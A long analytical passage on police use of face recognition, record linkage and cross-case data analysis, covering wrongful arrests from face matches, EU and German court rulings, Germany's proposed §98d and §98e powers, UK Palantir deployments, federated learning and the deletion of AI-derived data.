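Police have good reasons to want this ability, such as finding someone who threatens a child from an anonymous account. But the buyer "Uncle" may also write under another name in a forum for people with depression, and a program that links the two accounts reveals his illness as well as his name. If it links the wrong account, it attributes someone else's illness to him.

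### What officers did with face matches

Police forces usually tell officers to treat a face match as a lead, which they must confirm with other evidence. In several US cases, officers arrested the matched person with little or no further checking.

Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in Kentucky in 2024, accused of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to continue, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to Osorio's complaint, the detective's own department barred officers from identifying a suspect from a face match alone. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has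 yet decided whether he is liable.

Robert Dillon's case shows how a warrant application can hide the weakness of a match. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested him over an incident at a restaurant. The ACLU of Florida, a civil-liberties group that helps represent him, says on its page *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* that the suspect was a regular there, while Dillon lived five hours away and had told police he had never been to the town. A search of number-plate records had not placed his car near the restaurant. The group says police left these facts out of the application. The police department declined to comment on the suit, according to Jacksonville Today (2026).

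Officers sometimes try to confirm a face match by showing a witness a line-up of photographs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program selected the person for looking like the suspect, while the other people in the line-up may look nothing like the suspect. A witness may therefore pick a wrongly matched person because of the same resemblance. The ACLU (2024) made this argument in support of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. The victim had picked her from a line-up after a face search of petrol-station video. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025. Detroit police no longer arrest people solely because of a face match and have restricted arrests based on line-ups that follow one, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

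A wrong match can lead to months in jail and harm that continues after release. A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match, and her complaint alleges that North Dakota police had no corroborating evidence, according to McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Another man spent three months in jail after a wrong match by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office and lost his job, his home and custody of his children, according to the ACLU of Florida. In another Jacksonville case, a judge ordered the authorities to expunge an innocent father's case, but a police report remained, according to Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

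A Washington Post investigation confirmed eight wrongful arrests, seven of them of Black people. It also found that some officers had described uncorroborated results as a "100% match" (Fortune, 2025). More cases have emerged since, but we can't tell from them how often face searches go wrong, because nobody publishes a count of all searches and their outcomes. Most innocent people who appear on a candidate list never find out.

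Face searches can also clear people. Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man accused of causing a fatal crash, said he had been the passenger. His lawyer used a face search to find a stranger who had pulled Conlyn out of the car. The stranger confirmed Conlyn's account, and prosecutors dropped the charge. A ban would have made that witness much harder to find. A rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest would still have allowed the search and could have kept Osorio out of jail.

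### Are guesses protected, and does the file mark them?

In *Landeck*, the EU's Court of Justice said that the special protection of sensitive data also covers data that reveals sensitive information indirectly, through deduction or cross-referencing. It had reached the same conclusion under the GDPR in a 2022 Lithuanian case, where publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. Police therefore can't avoid the strict-necessity test in Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) by inferring an illness from clinic visits instead of reading a medical record.

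Wrong guesses about a person should have the same protection as correct ones. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court held that the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data apply whether or not the information is correct. The same reasoning fits the LED, because being wrongly recorded as a political extremist in a police file can hurt a person at least as much as being correctly recorded as one.

Article 7 of the LED adds a duty to keep facts apart from assessments, as far as possible. When police send data to another authority, they must also, as far as possible, add what it needs to judge the data's accuracy and reliability. For the invented phone, a file could record the results like this:

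| Misleading entry | Better entry |
|---|---|
| The man with the box is X | A search of 10 million faces returned 11 candidates; X ranked third; no other evidence yet |
| Photograph taken in Lyon | A model's estimate from the picture; the file contains no coordinates |
| "Uncle" is Y | A model linked the two accounts; officers have not confirmed the link |
| Clear picture of the suspect | AI-enhanced copy; see the original recording |

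Face-search software often shows how uncertain a match is by returning several candidates with scores, but officers tend to leave this information out of their reports. In the Ohio murder case against Qeyeon Tolbert, police used a Clearview AI search in their warrant application. Biometric Update reports that the affidavit did not mention that the software had also identified other people. In a brief on the case, the defence lawyers' association NACDL argued that the application presented a detective's undisclosed inference as fact.

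Article 7 did not apply to these cases because they are from the US, but European officers could make the same mistake. The article's qualifier, "as far as possible", should not be an obstacle, since a force can easily keep the full list of candidates, their scores and the threshold. It can also configure its case software to carry the label "estimate" into every report and diagram. Without that label, a diagram may show a model's estimated link in the same way as an actual phone call.

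### When police may take a suspect's face and fingerprints

Some of the faces in police databases belong to people who were arrested but never convicted. In its March ruling in *Comdribus*, the EU's Court of Justice (2026) limited how European police may collect these images.

eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics* describes the facts. French police had detained a climate activist after an unauthorised demonstration in Paris. He told them who he was, but refused to let them photograph him or take his fingerprints, and would not unlock his phone. A court acquitted him of organising the demonstration and of refusing access to the phone, but fined him €300 for refusing the photographs and fingerprints.

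The Court of Justice ruled that police may not routinely take biometric data from every suspect. Reasonable suspicion alone does not make collecting the data strictly necessary. National law must define the purposes of collection precisely enough, and police must decide in each case whether they need the data. According to eucrim, the relevant factors include the seriousness of the offence, the circumstances, possible links to other proceedings and the person's criminal record.

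Police must also give the suspect sufficient reasons to decide whether to challenge the decision. A court cannot make up for missing reasons by reviewing the case later. A country may punish people who refuse to give their data, even if it never prosecutes them for the original offence. It may do so only if taking the data was strictly necessary and the penalty is proportionate.

*Comdribus* concerned suspects, but its reasoning also applies to people who are not suspects. If suspicion is not enough to justify taking someone's facial data, appearing in the background of a suspect's photograph is an even weaker reason. Software that makes a template of every stranger's face stored on the invented phone creates biometric data about 200 people without anyone having considered them individually.

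Article 10 covers all processing of biometric data for identification, not only its collection. Police therefore have a weak argument if they say the ruling was about photographing a person in custody, not about analysing pictures they already hold. A more practical objection is that nobody could write separate reasons for 200 strangers. Police can meet it by giving reasons for each search. They could explain why the man with the box matters to the case, then make a template of his face and none of the other 199.

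### Faces from the open internet

A police database contains only people the state has photographed. Companies such as Clearview AI have built much larger collections by copying pictures from websites and social media. A person can end up in one of these collections because a friend posted a party photo that shows them.

European regulators have found this unlawful under the GDPR. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The regulators also told the company to stop, and some ordered it to delete the data of people in their countries.

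The decisions have had little visible effect on Clearview. The company has no office in the EU and disputes that the GDPR applies to it. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, saying that the company had ignored the European authorities. In 2023 a UK tribunal cancelled a £7.5 million fine because Clearview worked only for foreign law-enforcement and security bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that British data-protection law could apply and sent the case back.

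Regulators have had more success with Clearview's potential customers. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police for using Clearview, and the police had to comply because they are a public body under its jurisdiction. A European force that uses such a service today takes a clear legal risk. This reduces demand for the service in Europe, but it does not remove anyone's face from the database.

The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping, already in force, covers AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases with pictures from the internet or camera footage. Nobody may sell such systems, put them into service for this purpose or use them. However, the ban does not clearly cover searching an existing database that is no longer being expanded. It also covers only AI systems, so a police force could collect the pictures with an ordinary program and use AI only to compare the faces.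 The German government takes this view of the ban's scope, citing the European Commission's guidelines.

### Germany's plan for searching the web

The government explains its reading of the ban in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), a bill to amend the Code of Criminal Procedure. A new § 98d would let investigators use software to compare biometric data from a case, including voices as well as faces, with publicly accessible data on the internet. Publicly accessible data includes websites that require registration or payment, but not private messages, posts to a restricted group or live video.

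Police could search for a suspect or witness to identify them, find them or establish the facts. They could do so only if the offence was of considerable significance in the individual case and other methods would be much harder or hopeless. A prosecutor would order the search. In an emergency, certain police officers could order it themselves but would need the prosecutor's decision within 48 hours.

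The government argues that officers may already look for faces by hand with ordinary search engines, but that this is too slow and can fail when there is a lot of data. The case of Daniela Klette supports this argument. It also shows that a journalist may use a tool that detectives may not, which is hard to explain to victims. German police had been looking for Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction militant group, for about 30 years. In 2023 a journalist ran an old picture of her through the face-search site PimEyes and soon found photographs of a woman at a Berlin dance group. Police arrested Klette in Berlin in February 2024.

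The bill acknowledges that the search would take in data about many people, most of them uninvolved. The government considers the intrusion less serious because the comparison takes seconds, police see only the matches, and the software immediately deletes everything else. Officers would have to check each match by eye, make sure the picture is not AI-generated, and put the match and its web address in the file. These are sensible precautions, and several of the US arrests might not have happened if officers had followed similar rules and looked for other evidence.

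A 2025 expert opinion for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch concluded that such a search is technically hardly possible without a permanent database, which § 98d forbids. A force that had to collect 10 billion pictures for a single case, copying 1,000 a second, would need about 116 days before it could start comparing them. Searching only a few websites would be feasible, but it would probably have missed the pictures of Klette unless police had already known where to look.

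Police would therefore be tempted to ask a foreign company with an existing database. The bill states that § 98d does not itself authorise this, and that prosecutors would have to use international legal assistance. But a separate draft law would let the Federal Criminal Police Office approach providers outside the EU, including private ones, in cases that affect national security. Germany would then rely on a database that a foreign company had built from the same people's pictures, while forbidding its own police to keep one.

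Other objections concern supervision. Prosecutors would approve the searches, although EU law does not let them approve access even to phone-company data, and a face search of the whole internet affects far more people. Section 98d would require a log of the software, the time, the data and the unit responsible, but it does not expressly require written reasons, which it probably should after *Comdribus*.

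The government partly relies on safeguards in the AI Act that do not apply yet. The bill mentions a rule that two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and another that forbids harmful decisions based only on such a match. Both belong to the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed to December 2027. German lawmakers could write the same rules into § 98d so that they apply from the first search.

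The bill would require police to notify only the person whose face or voice they searched for. Someone the software wrongly matched would not be entitled to notice under that rule, even if officers had looked through their profile and questioned their neighbours. The government also plans no formal evaluation of the new power, so the public might never learn how many people were wrongly matched.

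## Linking data across cases and databases

Cross-case analysis is the automated searching and linking of data that police collected in separate cases. "Uncle", the buyer in the invented phone's messages, may already be in police files as a suspect in one town, a burglary victim in another and a man who once complained about his neighbour's dog. Cross-case analysis can show that one gang committed 20 burglaries in five districts, but it also pulls victims, witnesses and complainants into investigations of other people's crimes.

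### Deciding that two records are the same person

Police files rarely share an identity number, so software has to estimate whether a "Thomas Keller" in a burglary file is the "T. Keller" on a seized phone. Many programs still use a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. For each field, such as the name, it needs two probabilities. One, m, is the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person, which is below 100% because people move house and officers make typing errors. The other, u, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence. The program then calculates:

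odds of a match = starting odds × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × ...

Suppose the database holds 10 million people and Keller is one of them, so the odds that any one record is his start at about 1 to 10 million. One person in 10,000 shares his name, one in 60 his year of birth, one in 20,000 his full date of birth, and one in 200 his town. If m is 90% for the name, 95% for the year or date of birth and 80% for the town, the results are as follows.

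| Fields that agree | Odds of a match | Chance of the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Name and year of birth | 0.05 to 1 | 5% |
| Name, year of birth and town | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Name and full date of birth | 17 to 1 | 94% |
| Name, full date of birth and town | 2,700 to 1 | Over 99.9% |

A program that merged 100,000 pairs of records at the 94% level would make about 5,500 wrong merges. Fellegi and Sunter therefore proposed that a person check a middle band of doubtful pairs, but a large police database can produce more of these pairs than anyone has time to check.

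Even the last row is too optimistic for some people. The formula multiplies the fields as if they were independent, but a father and son may share a name, a town and a phone contract. Officials often enter 1 January for refugees whose date of birth they don't know, so a matching date of birth is much weaker evidence for them. Software that tolerates different spellings of a name transcribed from Arabic will find more true matches but also more false ones. A matching phone number can also mislead, because phone companies reassign numbers to new customers.

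### From records to a graph

Once the software has merged the records, it can build a knowledge graph, with each person, phone, address, car or event as a point and each call, stay or shared address as a line. An investigator can search for people connected to both a burglary in May and a burglary in June, or for the shortest chain between the phone's owner and a known thief. The software can also rank people by how many chains run through them.

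Such rankings can mislead. The number of a taxi firm or a pizza shop connects thousands of people who have never met, and a school secretary may look more central than a gang leader who uses a new phone every week. Analysts can remove such hubs or count only repeated contact, but only if they notice the hubs.

The graph also grows quickly. If each of the invented phone's 400 contacts has 400 contacts, and half of those 160,000 entries are duplicates, two steps reach about 80,000 people. A third step on the same assumption would reach 16 million, nearly the population of the Netherlands. Real networks overlap more as they grow, and police can follow only the connections they hold data on. If they have copied the phones of ten of the 400 contacts, the second step adds about 2,000 people, and that number rises with every phone they add to the system.

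When 80,000 people are within two steps of the phone's owner, a connection to one of them means very little. If they all live in a city of one million people with 50 convicted burglars spread at random, about four of the burglars would be among the 80,000 by chance. A report that the owner has "links to four convicted burglars" would be correct but almost useless.

Limiting how many steps a search can move from its starting point is a simple protection. In January 2014 President Barack Obama cut the limit for the US National Security Agency's searches of phone records from three steps to two. For an ordinary criminal case, one step may be a better default, with written reasons for each further step.

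### One wrong merge

Suppose the phone owner's dentist has the same name and year of birth as a man convicted of handling stolen goods, and the software merges their records, so that the dentist appears to have a conviction. The owner's call about a toothache then looks like a call to a known criminal, which seems to support the case against the owner. If the practice's phone connects to 400 patients, each of them also appears to be one step from that criminal.

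A mistaken merge can lead to more errors. If record A resembles B, and B resembles C, some programs combine all three even though A and C have nothing in common. New information about any of the people involved is then added to the combined record. An officer who later looks up one of these people finds a long file, and its length seems to confirm the match.

Police can limit the damage from a wrong merge by keeping the original records separate and storing each merge as a reversible link, with the fields that agreed and the estimated probability of a match. If the software has merged a dentist with a convict, splitting them removes the false connections from the graph, but not from a report an officer printed last month or the memory of a colleague who read it. The software would also have to record who received results based on the merge, so that somebody could warn them.

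### The 2023 judgment on Hesse and Hamburg

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that lawfully holding data is not enough to justify cross-case analysis. Police often defend such analysis on the ground that they already hold the data lawfully.

The case concerned police laws in Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham, the US company Palantir's program for linking police databases. Its police used their version, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. Both laws allowed automated analysis to avert certain dangers and to prevent serious offences before any specific danger existed. They governed preventive policing, which German law separates from the prosecution of past crimes.

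According to the court, analysing stored data interferes again with people's right to control their own data, because police use the data for a purpose other than the one they collected it for and because the analysis can produce knowledge that no single file contained. For example, if a woman reports a burglary, witnesses a crash outside a clinic and gives evidence against a violent neighbour, the three files together may reveal where she lives, that she is ill and whom she fears.

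How serious the interference is depends on the data and the method. The court's main criteria work roughly like this:

| Feature | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and amount of data | A few police databases | Large collections, or data from phone taps and bugged homes |
| People included | Suspects and convicted people | Also witnesses, victims and bystanders |
| Search | Looks for matches to facts from a case | Looks for unusual patterns without a specific lead |
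| Result | Shows the matching records | Assesses people, for example as dangerous |
| Software | Officers can follow each step | Self-learning systems whose workings officers may be unable to check |

The court also warned that software from private companies or other countries may allow manipulation or unnoticed access by outsiders.

If a law permits a serious interference, police may use the analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only if facts point to a sufficiently specific danger. Lawmakers can drop the requirement of a specific danger only if they limit the data and methods so tightly that the interference becomes much less serious. They must set the main limits themselves rather than leave them to the police.

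Neither law met this standard. The prevention clauses put almost no limits on data or methods, yet did not require a specific danger. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and Hesse's incompatible with the constitution, but allowed Hesse to keep using its provision, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023.

The judgment helps uninvolved people by treating their presence in the data as a reason for stricter rules. A weakness is that it lets lawmakers choose between narrowing the analysis and raising the threshold for using it. A state that requires a specific danger can still search the records of a great many witnesses once such a danger exists.

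### What the states did next

The court had rejected two laws without ruling out the technique, and many legislatures treated the ruling as instructions for writing new ones. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* ("new game, new luck"), describes a wave of federal and state legislation. The federal government's bill on prosecutions, Bundestag paper 21/6806, lists seven states whose police laws now permit pooled analysis: Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria, Berlin, Hamburg, Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Rhineland-Palatinate. One state, which the bill doesn't name, has budgeted €25 million a year for its platform.

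Some of the new laws are narrower than the old ones. Hesse and Hamburg now exclude data from certain highly intrusive measures, and Hesse requires police to categorise and label personal data and control which officers can use it. But Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* ("the analysis forgets nothing"), cannot see why lawmakers have made so little use of the court's advice. They consider the choice of databases an especially effective way to control how deeply the analysis intrudes. Leaving out the system that records everyday police work, for example, would remove many people who only reported something.

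In *KI für alle* ("AI for everyone"), a critique in the civil-liberties journal CILIP, Jennissen (2026) sees the extensive use of AI as the defining feature of the new police laws. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* ("The new DNA of police law"), Pfeffer (2026) considers many of the constitutional limits still unsettled. Pfeffer also regards the analysis tools as generally high-risk under the AI Act, whose main duties do not apply until December 2027.

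The Constitutional Court could settle some of these limits. Bäuerle reports that constitutional complaints against two of the new provisions are pending. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the group supporting the journalist Hendrik Torner, challenged Bavaria's rules in July 2025.

### What § 98e would allow

The federal bill would extend pooled analysis from preventing crimes to prosecuting them. Its § 98e covers analysis across cases, alongside § 98d on face and voice searches.

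Under § 98e, investigators could search a police platform to solve an offence or find a wanted person. Facts would have to support the suspicion of an offence on the list that also governs phone tapping, and the offence would have to be serious in the individual case. The list includes murder and handling stolen goods commercially or as part of a gang. The case against the invented phone's owner might therefore qualify if the owner dealt in stolen goods as a business, but not if the owner had sold one stolen watch.

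The Bundestag paper sorts the data into three groups.

| Data | May § 98e searches include it? |
|---|---|
| Reports, case files, police information systems and messages between forces | Yes |
| Phone taps, connection records, tower dumps and the contents of seized devices | Only where necessary |
| Secret online searches of devices and bugged homes in other cases | No |

The first group already includes many uninvolved people. The government acknowledges that everyday police records cover people who file complaints, give tips or witness something, and that including them makes the interference more serious.

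The limit on the second group is looser than it looks. Before including seized phones, officers need some factual indication that the data could be connected to their search. Under the government's explanation, a connection by subject is enough, and this can mean only that two cases belong to the same field of crime. On a broad reading, a search about stolen watches could then cover the contents of every phone police seized over stolen goods, including data about the 745 uninvolved people on the invented phone.

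Police can also reach data from seized devices through investigators' reports that summarise a phone's contents. The limit doesn't apply to these reports because they count as ordinary case data. If an officer uses AI to write a ten-page summary of a phone and files it, later searches could include the summary without the extra test. The rule on seized devices will give less protection as police write more of these AI summaries.

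The limits on method are better. An officer would have to start every search manually, using search terms from a specific case. The results must show which stored records they are based on and why. The explanation rules out searches for connections without a lead, scores that rank people by risk, and invented crime scenarios. Police could not connect the platform directly to the internet or to registers such as the population register, though they could add individual records from them.

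Police could use AI, including language models, within these limits, for instance to find burglaries committed in a similar way. This use is sensible because it compares crimes before people. But the bill permits searches for "relationships or connections" between people, groups, places and objects in general, and sets no maximum number of steps. One permitted search could therefore reach the 80,000 people in the example.

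### Who approves a search?

Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* ("the state as a digital vassal"), objects that both new sections set their thresholds too low and that neither requires a judge's approval. She also argues that the technology will increasingly help determine which patterns look suspicious.

The strongest of these objections is that the bill doesn't require a judge's approval. The government justifies Section 98e by noting that it uses the same list of offences as phone tapping, but German police normally need a court order to tap a phone. Section 98d would at least require a prosecutor's order. Section 98e requires no advance approval, only that the user give reasons and the system keep a log. The government suggests that a form could collect the reasons, with some facts to type in or select. Dutch experience with phone requests suggests that such forms will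 soon be filled with standard blocks of text.

This also weakens the prior review that *Landeck* requires. A judge might approve a search of the hypothetical phone for three months of messages about watches. Under § 98e, officers working on another case could later search the stored copy relying on their own reasons, subject to the general rules on reusing data. It would be reasonable to require a judge's approval for any search that includes seized phones, phone taps or tower dumps, because these hold the most about people who are not suspects, though requiring it for every simple name check would be excessive.

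### Is the pool itself unlawful?

Most of this dispute is about searches, but Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* ("unconstitutional super-database"), argues that the law is violated before anyone searches. To make their databases searchable together, police can build a permanent pool of data that includes victims, witnesses and bystanders. Botta regards this pooling as a serious interference in itself. Existing and planned laws set no threshold for adding data to the pool and no limit on how long it stays there, which he considers enough to make them unconstitutional.

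The government has confirmed the factual part of his argument. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had worried that § 98e would work only if police had already pooled the data in response to a specific danger. The government replied that police prepare the data permanently and independently of any specific danger.

Under the bill, pooling data does not extend storage periods, because each source database's deletion dates, labels and access rules continue to apply. If a witness's record must be deleted from the original system after five years, it must also be deleted from the platform. This depends on the software carrying out the deletion, which the bill requires.

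The government's position is weaker on the threshold question. A witness whose record stays in a pool for years has a stronger complaint than the drivers in the Constitutional Court's 2018 decision on number-plate checks. The government can respond that police already hold the witness's record and can look it up, so a common index changes little until somebody uses it.

Much depends on what "pooled" means. If the platform only lets an officer search ten databases with one query, the pool adds little to what police already know. If it merges records and draws connections in advance, it produces new information about the witness, including possible false merges, before any crime gives a reason for it. The Bundesrat complained that the bill left this unclear, and listed possible meanings from a technical connection to a complete picture. The government answered that pooling means preparing data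 so that officers can search it uniformly, for example by copying it onto the platform. That wording does not clearly exclude merging in advance. Lawmakers could meet much of Botta's objection by requiring the software to link records only after an authorised search and to delete any links that prove irrelevant.

### The case for linking, and the bill's progress

The government has a strong practical case for linking data. Officers now often have to enter the same name or number into several systems, which takes time and causes copying errors, and they may miss a connection that would solve the case. Linking can also protect people who are not suspects, such as a victim who has reported the same stalker in two towns to officers who don't know of each other.

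The Bundesrat wanted § 98e to go further and itself authorise police to pool data for prosecutions, because states without a suitable police law would otherwise gain nothing. It also saw no reason to leave out prosecutors' own data. The government has promised to consider the request on pooling. *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), the recommendations of the Bundesrat's committees, also contained two proposals that the full chamber did not adopt in June. The legal affairs committee wanted to delete the special logging rules, which it considered duplicates of general data-protection law. Another recommendation would have made the list of permitted methods open-ended, so that software could also link things nobody has yet thought of. This would have conflicted with the 2023 judgment, which requires the law itself to limit the methods.

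The government sent the bill to parliament on 1 July. The Bundestag first debated the new digital powers a week later (dpa-AFX, *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei*, 2026). By then, opponents had collected more than 167,000 signatures against the package (Baack, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*, 2026).

On 21 September the Bundestag's interior committee heard experts on three government bills about digital investigative powers. Accounts of the hearing differ in emphasis. Köver's Netzpolitik article *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026) reports that experts found the powers far too broad and warned that they might not survive in court. *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026), a notice from the Bundestag's news service, describes opinions ranging from approval, sometimes with requests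 for changes, to complete rejection.

Section 98e was probably not yet law in early December 2026. The Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), a notice of 20 October, described the powers for automated data analysis as "planned", and there had been no news of a final vote since. Even if Section 98e passed, police could not use it everywhere immediately, because the federal and state police laws would first need matching provisions that release the pooled data for prosecutions.

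### The United Kingdom: sharing first

British police have shared intelligence nationally through the Police National Database since 2011. The case that led to it is a good argument for linking files. In 2002 Ian Huntley, a school caretaker, murdered two ten-year-old girls in Soham. An official inquiry found that Humberside police had known of several earlier allegations of sexual offences against him, but that this information had not come up when another force checked him for the caretaker job.

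Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (July 2026) predicts a huge increase in data sharing between forces. Tools under development with Palantir will let investigators use AI to analyse data from phones and to process sensitive data. If such tools connect phone extractions from different forces, a friend's message to a suspect in Leeds could turn up in an investigation in Kent.

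In 2025 Liberty Investigates and the *i* newspaper reported that an earlier Palantir pilot in Bedfordshire included data on vulnerable victims, children and witnesses as well as suspects. The force described it as an exploratory project with data that police already held. Germany's Constitutional Court found the same defence insufficient in 2023, but no British court has ruled the same way on police analysis platforms. British police rely mainly on general police powers and Part 3 of the Data Protection Act, and no specific law limits which databases they may link or for which offences.

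Police and Palantir usually point to three safeguards: police control of the data, access rights for each user and a log of every search. Access rights and logs help against an officer who looks up a former partner, but they do little for a witness whose record appears in an authorised search, because no one is breaking the rules. The logs have also become less informative since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the duty to record an officer's justification for consulting or disclosing data. The duty was removed partly because an officer misusing the data was unlikely to record the real reason. However, the reasons recorded by other officers would help an auditor judge whether a search of 80,000 people had been necessary.

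Not every force supports the plans. Five forces in the East Midlands are leaving a Palantir pilot because the regional unit running it decided not to continue, according to *Revealed: Five police forces to drop Palantir surveillance tool* (Amin and Gelder, 2026). Forces would find it harder to leave a national system that all other forces use than to leave a pilot.

### Learning from several agencies' data without pooling it

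Police may also want to combine data to train better software. One force may have too few pictures of stolen watches to train a reliable classifier, but ten forces together may have enough. Federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, lets them train one model without sending their pictures to each other.

1. A coordinator sends every force the same starting model, which consists of many numerical settings.
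2. Each force trains the model on its own pictures, on its own computers.
3. Each force returns the changed settings and keeps the pictures.
4. The coordinator averages the settings, giving more weight to forces with more pictures, and sends out the new model. The forces repeat the process until the model stops improving.

If force k has nₖ of the n pictures and arrives at the setting wₖ, the new setting is:

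w = (n₁/n)w₁ + (n₂/n)w₂ + ...

Suppose three forces have 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 pictures, and one of the model's settings comes out as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The average, weighted by number of pictures, is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. The largest force has the most influence, so the model may work worse on the slang or street scenes of a small rural force.

Uninvolved people benefit because there is no new central copy of their pictures to misuse or steal. But the settings can reveal some of the data behind them. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training pictures from a participant's shared updates, at least for small batches. Forces can encrypt the updates so that the coordinator sees only their sum, or add random noise to them. Noise makes reconstruction harder, but enough of it also makes the model less accurate.

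Federated learning doesn't make the training lawful either. The objections to training on case data still apply to each force's pictures, including that they are being used for a new purpose and are hard to delete.

Federated learning cannot replace cross-case analysis. A federated model can learn what stolen watches look like, but a detective in one city cannot use it to find out that "Uncle" is also a suspect in another. To find such links, agencies can use private matching, in which each side learns only which entries both hold. Exchanging scrambled phone numbers would not be safe, because a computer can scramble every possible number within minutes and compare the results. Proper private matching uses cryptography that prevents this.

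The EU's financial intelligence units, which receive banks' reports of suspicious payments, have used a tool based on a similar idea, called Ma3tch. Each unit shares a filter computed from the names in its files instead of the names themselves. Another unit can check its own names against the filter and, if there is probably a match, request the file, giving reasons.

Police forces could handle many cross-case questions this way. Records about the dentist's patients and the witness to the crash would stay in their own force's files unless a specific query matched them. Detectives would lose the ability to explore a whole network at once, which matters in organised crime cases, and a shared name could still produce a false match. But a false match between two files would lead to a request that someone has to read and answer before the error could spread to 400 other people.

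## Keeping, deleting and telling people

By the end of the stolen-goods case, investigators may have used 30 of the 60,000 messages on the hypothetical phone. Article 4 of the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) forbids police from keeping the rest in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Under Article 5, national law must set time limits for deleting data or for reviewing whether police still need it. Neither article sets a number of years, and police can nearly always find a reason to keep the complete copy a little longer.

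### Why irrelevant data stays

The hash that proves a copy is unaltered normally covers the whole copy. If police delete family photographs from the copy, the hash no longer matches, and the defence can't easily check that nobody changed the remaining messages. Police can avoid this by calculating a separate hash for each message and photograph before deleting anything.

Separate hashes don't help a defendant who later needs something that police have deleted. A receipt that nobody noticed at trial may matter on appeal, or ten years later if a court reopens the case. Deleting irrelevant data as soon as detectives finish with it would therefore harm some innocent defendants. It would be better to seal the full copy until the appeals are over, then delete it unless the defence objects. If police drop the case, they have much less reason to keep it.

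Police also keep data after a case ends when they use it in another one. In the Greater Manchester case, messages from the phone of a woman who faced no further action appeared in another activist's evidence file. Dutch law requires prosecutors to destroy phone-tap records two months after a case has ended and they have notified the people concerned. But if a prosecutor releases the records for another investigation, police may keep them until that investigation ends.

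Removing one message from a backup may mean restoring and rewriting the whole backup. A force can instead encrypt each case's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the case is over, which makes every backup of that case unreadable. This method can't delete one friend's messages from a case that is still open unless those messages have their own key.

### What AI tools leave behind

AI analysis produces new data from the original messages and pictures. For example, police could delete everything the phone owner's friend sent about a clinic but keep the data their software produced from it.

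| What remains | What it can still reveal |
|---|---|
| Transcript of a voice message | Everything the friend said |
| Embedding, the list of numbers used for searching by meaning | Much of the original wording |
| Line in a knowledge graph | That the two were in touch, and how often |
| Face template | The friend's presence in other pictures |
| AI summary in a report | The illness, in the software's words |
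| Model trained on the messages | Sometimes fragments of the text |

Short texts can be recovered from their embeddings, even though an embedding looks meaningless. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues exactly reconstructed 92% of texts about 25 words long. Their program needed access to the model that had made the embeddings, which a police force or its supplier would have. An embedding of the clinic message should therefore count as health data about the friend.

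The duty to erase also applies to derived data, because derived data is personal data. To comply, police need software that records which message each item came from. The software can then delete the transcript and the embedding together with the message. A link in the graph is harder to deal with, because it may rest on three messages, only one of which police have to delete. A summary of 50 messages has to be rewritten without the deleted one.

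When police erase data, Article 16 also requires them to tell anyone who received it, and the recipients must then erase their own copies.

### Old copies in a new case: Ganias

In *United States v. Ganias*, US courts came close to limiting how long investigators may keep irrelevant files. In November 2003, Army investigators copied the hard drives of three computers belonging to Stavros Ganias, an accountant in Connecticut. They suspected one of his clients of fraud, and their warrant did not cover his personal records. About a year later, they had picked out the relevant files but kept the complete copies. One investigator later described these as "the government's property, not Mr. Ganias' property".

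Tax investigators then began to suspect Ganias himself. In April 2006 they got a new warrant and found his own financial records in the old copies. The same records were no longer on his computers, because he had changed the files. A court convicted him of tax evasion.

In 2014, three judges of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, threw out the conviction. They held that the government could not keep files the warrant did not cover for two and a half years and then use them in a new case. The full court reheard the appeal and restored the conviction in 2016 because the investigators had relied on the second warrant in good faith. It did not decide whether keeping the files had been lawful, but it noted that investigators may need a complete copy to prove that evidence is authentic, and that a defendant may need it too.

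Ganias was a third party when investigators copied his computers. If courts allow police to keep complete copies indefinitely and search them again with a new warrant, everyone whose data is on a suspect's phone faces the same risk. The new warrant gives them some protection, because a judge has to find probable cause, but it cannot undo the advantage investigators gain from having kept data they had no right to search.

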